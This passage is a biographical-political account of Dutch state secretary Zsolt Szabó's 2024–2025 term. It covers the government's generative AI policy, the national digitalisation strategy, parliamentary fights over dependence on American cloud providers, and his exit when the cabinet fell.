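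Szabó replaced it on 22 April 2025 with a policy for every level of government, including provinces and municipalities. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI* encourages public bodies to consider generative AI when they look for solutions to problems. They may buy, build or use it if they comply with the law, have a clear purpose and have analysed the risks with a varied group of experts. As part of that analysis, they should check whether a less intrusive method would work and whether they could stop quickly if something went wrong. Supplier contracts must cover who gets the data, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may train its models on what users type.

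For example, a municipality may run a chatbot that helps staff find internal documents if it has done the analysis and made those agreements, but a civil servant may not put the same documents into a free chatbot on consumer terms. Staff can try new systems in a controlled environment separate from their real work, as long as they use no sensitive or confidential data.

The change was smaller than Computable suggested when it reported that civil servants could now go all out within these conditions. The new text is, if anything, stricter on consumer chatbots, because it drops the exception for suppliers and users who can prove that they comply. It does relax the procedure, by letting organisations choose a form of risk analysis that suits the case and giving them until the end of 2025 to meet the new rules. Municipalities also got a practical guide, which partly met a request that Willem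 Bantema, a researcher at NHL Stenden, had made to Szabó in Gemeente.nu at the start of his term.

The policy recommends applications that European organisations develop and manage, partly because some other applications handle Dutch poorly and partly to avoid dependence on countries outside the EU. It also gives preference to open models and, where possible, open-source software, provided that this does not make the system less secure. This preference is surprising because Szabó had mocked a "hosanna story" about open source in 2004, though Van Huffelen's policy had already contained a similar one.

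Six Dijkstra wanted to go further and had asked in January whether the government should, in principle, run generative AI on its own computers instead of in the cloud, so that citizens' data would not end up with large technology companies. Szabó called this a very important subject and promised to take it into account in the new policy, but the policy does not mention running models locally. Parliament had meanwhile passed a motion by Six Dijkstra on the subject, and Szabó announced a study of how the government could make local use the norm for all AI models.

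Four days before he presented the policy, Szabó answered questions from two VVD MPs, Silvio Erkens and Martijn Buijsse, about possible savings from generative AI. They had read a report in which Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, claimed that the technology could save up to €20 billion in the public sector and yield the equivalent of 255,000 to 465,000 full-time jobs. Szabó agreed that there were opportunities and possibly considerable savings, but would not endorse a figure (Erkens, Buijsse and Szabó, 2025). He also corrected the MPs for describing a forecast of 425,000 public-sector vacancies in 2033 as a current shortage.

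To support his caution, he cited a review of studies in which people working with AI had mixed results and were less productive at tasks that consisted mainly of making decisions. Much of a government's work is making decisions, on permits, benefits and objections. Dutch public bodies were already testing internal chatbots and tools that help with objections and requests for information, but most had not yet measured the effects. He wrote that faster was not always better. He was more cautious here than in his January speech, in which he had presented savings as a straightforward result of automation.

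He still wanted the government to embrace AI, "without being naive". He accepted that human oversight could reduce the risks and noted that the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which probably include several government uses. When asked whether the conditions for using AI in the Netherlands were in order, he said they were well met for now and gave the work on implementing the Act as one example. Less than four months later, the Netherlands missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act.

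## What else did he do in office, and why did he leave?

Szabó's main project was the Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie (NDS), a ten-page digitalisation strategy for every level of Dutch government. AI was one of its seven priorities. In April 2025 he told MPs that he spent half his time on Kingdom relations and half on digitalisation, and that he wanted to give at least 90% of the digital half to the strategy, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). He planned to launch it on 6 June 2025, but the cabinet fell on 3 June.

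### One government

Szabó (2024) wrote in his launch letter of 7 November, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, that public bodies kept asking people for the same data because each layer of government had digitised its existing procedures without rethinking the whole process. The strategy itself, Rijksoverheid's *De Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2025), describes separate organisations that each have their own cloud strategy, approach to cybersecurity and version of much the same AI system, as well as old systems that do not connect.

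His remedy was for public bodies to act as one government. "Most people don't see separate government bodies, but simply The Government," he said in NL Digital Government's *Szabó Introduces New Dutch Digitalisation Strategy* (2024). Ministries, provinces, municipalities, water authorities and the agencies that deal with the public would agree on a few priorities, use the same standards and share systems. He would coordinate the work.

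This was largely the argument of *De Belgen voorbij*, but his method had changed. In 2003 he had wanted a single infrastructure for all public services. Now he needed the consent of organisations he could not command, and he promised in his letter that the strategy would connect existing plans and explicitly not replace them.

He got that consent on 2 December, when the umbrella organisations of the other governments and agencies backed seven priorities. In his next letter, published under the same title (Tweede Kamer, 2024), he sorted them into three levels. Two were goals: accessible services for citizens and businesses, and a more resilient government that depended less on others for its technology. Two concerned organisation: political steering with closer cooperation, and the digital skills of civil servants. The last three were technologies: AI, data and the cloud. He expected to send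 parliament the finished strategy in April 2025.

### Objections in parliament

MPs' first complaint was about money. For the budget debate of 11 November 2024, Barbara Kathmann of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA and the PVV MP Valize had tried to trace spending on three recent EU digital laws. One was the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The AP was to get extra money for its work under that law, but the Justice Ministry's budget did not mention it. Kathmann said this made it very hard for MPs to check whether the policy worked. She told Szabó and his two colleagues that she would rather have faced one minister for digital affairs with a proper budget.

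Szabó did not dispute the findings. He explained that the budget listed hardware and software purchases separately but included the digital part of other policies in larger sums. He had just been to Denmark, where, he said, 40% of digital spending went to central government, 40% to municipalities and 20% to provinces. A split by layer of government would not have shown Kathmann what a particular law cost. The Tweede Kamer reported that he asked for time and said the strategy would also deal with financing.

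By the debate of 23 April 2025, MPs were complaining that the strategy was late. Martijn Buijsse of the VVD said it should have arrived long ago. Marieke Koekkoek of the pro-European party Volt asked Szabó to stop answering suggestions with "good point, I'll take it along" and to say what the strategy contained. He replied that he would have liked to have it ready in November, but that the other governments had to agree. He said he hoped the document was 99.5% finished, and he invited everyone watching to the launch, which he called "once in a lifetime".

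Valize was harsher about DigiD, which parents and court-appointed administrators still could not use properly on behalf of the people they legally represented. The previous government had written in 2023 that two tools for this had passed their tests and were ready for use, yet in March 2025 Szabó was still working on the problem. Valize called it a disgrace. Szabó answered that trials at a Maastricht hospital and in Rotterdam and The Hague had shown that one of the tools was unsuitable for wide use, because every agency would need a separate connection to it. The planned start on 1 July was no longer feasible, and he promised an update within a month.

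Six Dijkstra, the NSC MP who had questioned him about AI, thought the real obstacle was Szabó's mandate. He said that whenever parliament asked for something across the whole government, the cabinet used Article 44 of the constitution as an excuse, reading it as barring one minister from taking responsibility for another's ministry. He wanted independent legal advice on how much room the article left. Szabó agreed at once and said he was considering an advisory body. He said people, himself included, had been talking about central direction for twenty years. He promised to report back in the third quarter of 2025 but left office before then.

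### The dispute over American clouds

A cloud service lets an organisation rent storage and software in a supplier's data centres. Dutch public bodies had been moving to cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and after Trump returned to office many MPs came to see this as a security risk. Six Dijkstra called the danger "push-button power", meaning the White House could switch off Dutch services by decree. He pointed to Trump's sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which might cut off the court's cloud access. He also asked whether people could still receive benefits or file tax returns if the tax office lost access after its move to Microsoft 365.

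Computable reported that Szabó had already promised Kathmann he would prevent irreversible moves abroad until parliament had debated them. It did so on 13 March 2025. According to Tweede Kamer's *Migraties van overheids-ICT naar het buitenland* (2025), Kathmann said that for two-thirds of the government's outsourced cloud services, nobody knew whether they were risky. She wanted to halt the planned moves and build a small Dutch state cloud, for confidential email and data storage only.

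Kathmann's main motion, *Motie van het lid Kathmann c.s* (2025), would have given Szabó a veto. It asked the government to stop moving its IT to American tech giants unless Szabó had approved the move, parliament had been told in time and there was independent evidence that services to citizens were at risk. Five days later parliament adopted it and seven related motions. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Migraties van overheids-ICT naar het buitenland* (2025) shows that the coalition split, with NSC and BBB voting for the halt and the PVV and the VVD against it. The PVV opposed five of the eight motions.

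Szabó had advised against the halt and two of the other motions. In a letter of 7 April, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), he explained how he would carry out all three, but he spent much of it explaining why he would not do what MPs had asked. He wrote that ministries were responsible for their own use of the cloud and that approving individual moves did not fit his role. He also said that international procurement and trade agreements prevented him from reserving contracts for European companies. He offered stricter cloud rules by the middle of the year and, within the cabinet's term, a "sovereign" government cloud for data too sensitive for a commercial service.

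Parliament had voted to give Szabó control over one important part of government IT, and he turned it down, which was odd for someone who had asked for central direction since 2003. The cabinet's reading of Article 44 gave him a reason, but Six Dijkstra replied on 23 April that a motion is addressed to the whole cabinet, which could have acted together.

At the same meeting, the D66 MP Van der Werf made a narrower request for a temporary stop on moving sensitive data. Szabó refused this too. He said that the EU's privacy agreement with the United States was still legally in force and that each organisation could weigh the risk for itself. When she asked how many of them kept sensitive data with American services, he said there was no complete central overview, and that ministries were still catching up on their plans for leaving a supplier. This undercut his first answer, because he was relying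 on ministries to manage risks without knowing how widespread they were.

He did share the aim of becoming less dependent. Kathmann thought it would take ten years, while Szabó hoped for five to ten, with AI speeding up the writing of software. He confirmed attending the Paris AI summit in February and said he wanted to spend as much as possible of Europe's new AI money in and around the Netherlands. But he did not think a sovereign cloud had to be free of American technology. He cited a cloud in Luxembourg that was cut off from the internet but still used American products. He said Europe was furthest behind in the software that citizens and civil servants use directly.

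Buijsse named Capgemini, where Szabó had worked for seventeen years, as one of three companies that dominated the market for government IT and created large, expensive dependencies. Szabó acknowledged in general terms that the government depended on suppliers and said he was working on a purchasing strategy that would make it easier to switch. He did not mention Capgemini in his answer.

His last full day in office was 2 June. He and Beljaarts were back in committee that day to discuss "Clouds on the horizon", a paper by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann on the same problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een notaoverleg*, 2025).

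### Kingdom relations

Szabó's priorities for the Caribbean part of his job were good governance and solid financial management, both of which he thought the islands needed to become more self-reliant. In August 2024, after visiting Curaçao, he discussed the "national package" of reforms with Curaçao Chronicle and called it tough work. He said that policy had to deliver concrete results and that he had no interest in "nice policy documents" that nobody followed through on.

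When he left, he named two results. A food security fund had supported entrepreneurs on the islands, and every resident of Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba would receive a *burgerservicenummer*, the personal number whose introduction he had debated as an MP in 2006. People in the European Netherlands have had these numbers since 2007, and residents without one are harder to connect to digital services. Both results are concrete, as he had promised, though neither has much to do with the islands' public finances.

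### The fall of the cabinet

Wilders took the PVV out of the coalition on the morning of 3 June 2025 because the VVD, NSC and BBB would not sign his ten-point plan for a stricter asylum policy. The dispute involved neither of Szabó's portfolios. The Daily Herald's *Zsolt Szabó reflects on Cabinet fall and legacy in Kingdom Relations* (2025) says that, according to the newspaper NRC, he and his PVV colleagues were caught off guard. He reportedly learned the news from a text message while preparing a presentation on digitalisation.

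A Dutch cabinet that resigns normally stays on as a caretaker until a new one takes over, which can take many months. It handles current business and leaves controversial decisions to its successor. All the parties in the previous cabinet stayed on after it fell in 2023. This time the King asked the ministers of the three remaining parties to stay, but Wilders told his own people to leave at once, as Diario's *Minister Uitermark a tuma temporalmente trabao over di Zsolt Szabó* (2025) reported from Aruba. Szabó was not a party member, but he held one of the PVV's posts and left with the others.

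Szabó wrote on social media, "I would have liked to finish the job ..." He thanked everyone who had worked on a digital government and a stronger Kingdom. He did not criticise Wilders in the statement.

### What happened to the strategy

Uitermark, the interior minister, took over his work temporarily. On 12 June the government announced that the work would pass to Eddie van Marum of BBB, the state secretary for Groningen, where gas extraction had caused earthquakes. By then the municipalities, water authorities and public agencies had written to the cabinet asking for the strategy as soon as possible. Parliament's digital affairs committee did the same on 16 June.

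Van Marum published it on 4 July. In his covering letter (Tweede Kamer, 2025), he thanked Szabó for the movement he had started and said he would continue it as far as parliament allowed a caretaker cabinet to. The published version kept six of the seven priorities from December. It omitted political steering, which Szabó had already left out when he listed the priorities in April, although he still spoke of seven.

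New bodies would handle the steering. Central government, other levels of government and the agencies would meet as equals at a "Thorbecke table", named after the nineteenth-century statesman who shaped the Dutch system of government. A council of experts would advise them, and a joint programme would carry out the projects. Common standards and some shared systems would become compulsory, though organisations could adopt the standards at their own pace. These arrangements did not give the state secretary power over other ministers' IT.

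In April Szabó had said he wanted to start on a sovereign cloud during the cabinet's term. The strategy says that the government must invest in such a service, but commits it only to "an exploration" of how to build one. This was close to the cabinet's position in January, when it responded to the "Clouds on the horizon" paper in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025). The letter said the cabinet would have to study whether a sovereign government cloud was possible.

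The strategy did not settle funding either. It announced a joint investment agenda, and MPs asked why the government had not presented one at the same time (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had also sent the ministry written questions on 23 May about its growing dependence on American tech companies. Van Marum answered them on 19 September (Kathmann, Six Dijkstra and Van Marum, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

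Van Marum held both of Szabó's portfolios until the cabinet of D66 leader Rob Jetten took office on 23 February 2026. Digital policy then went to Aerdts.
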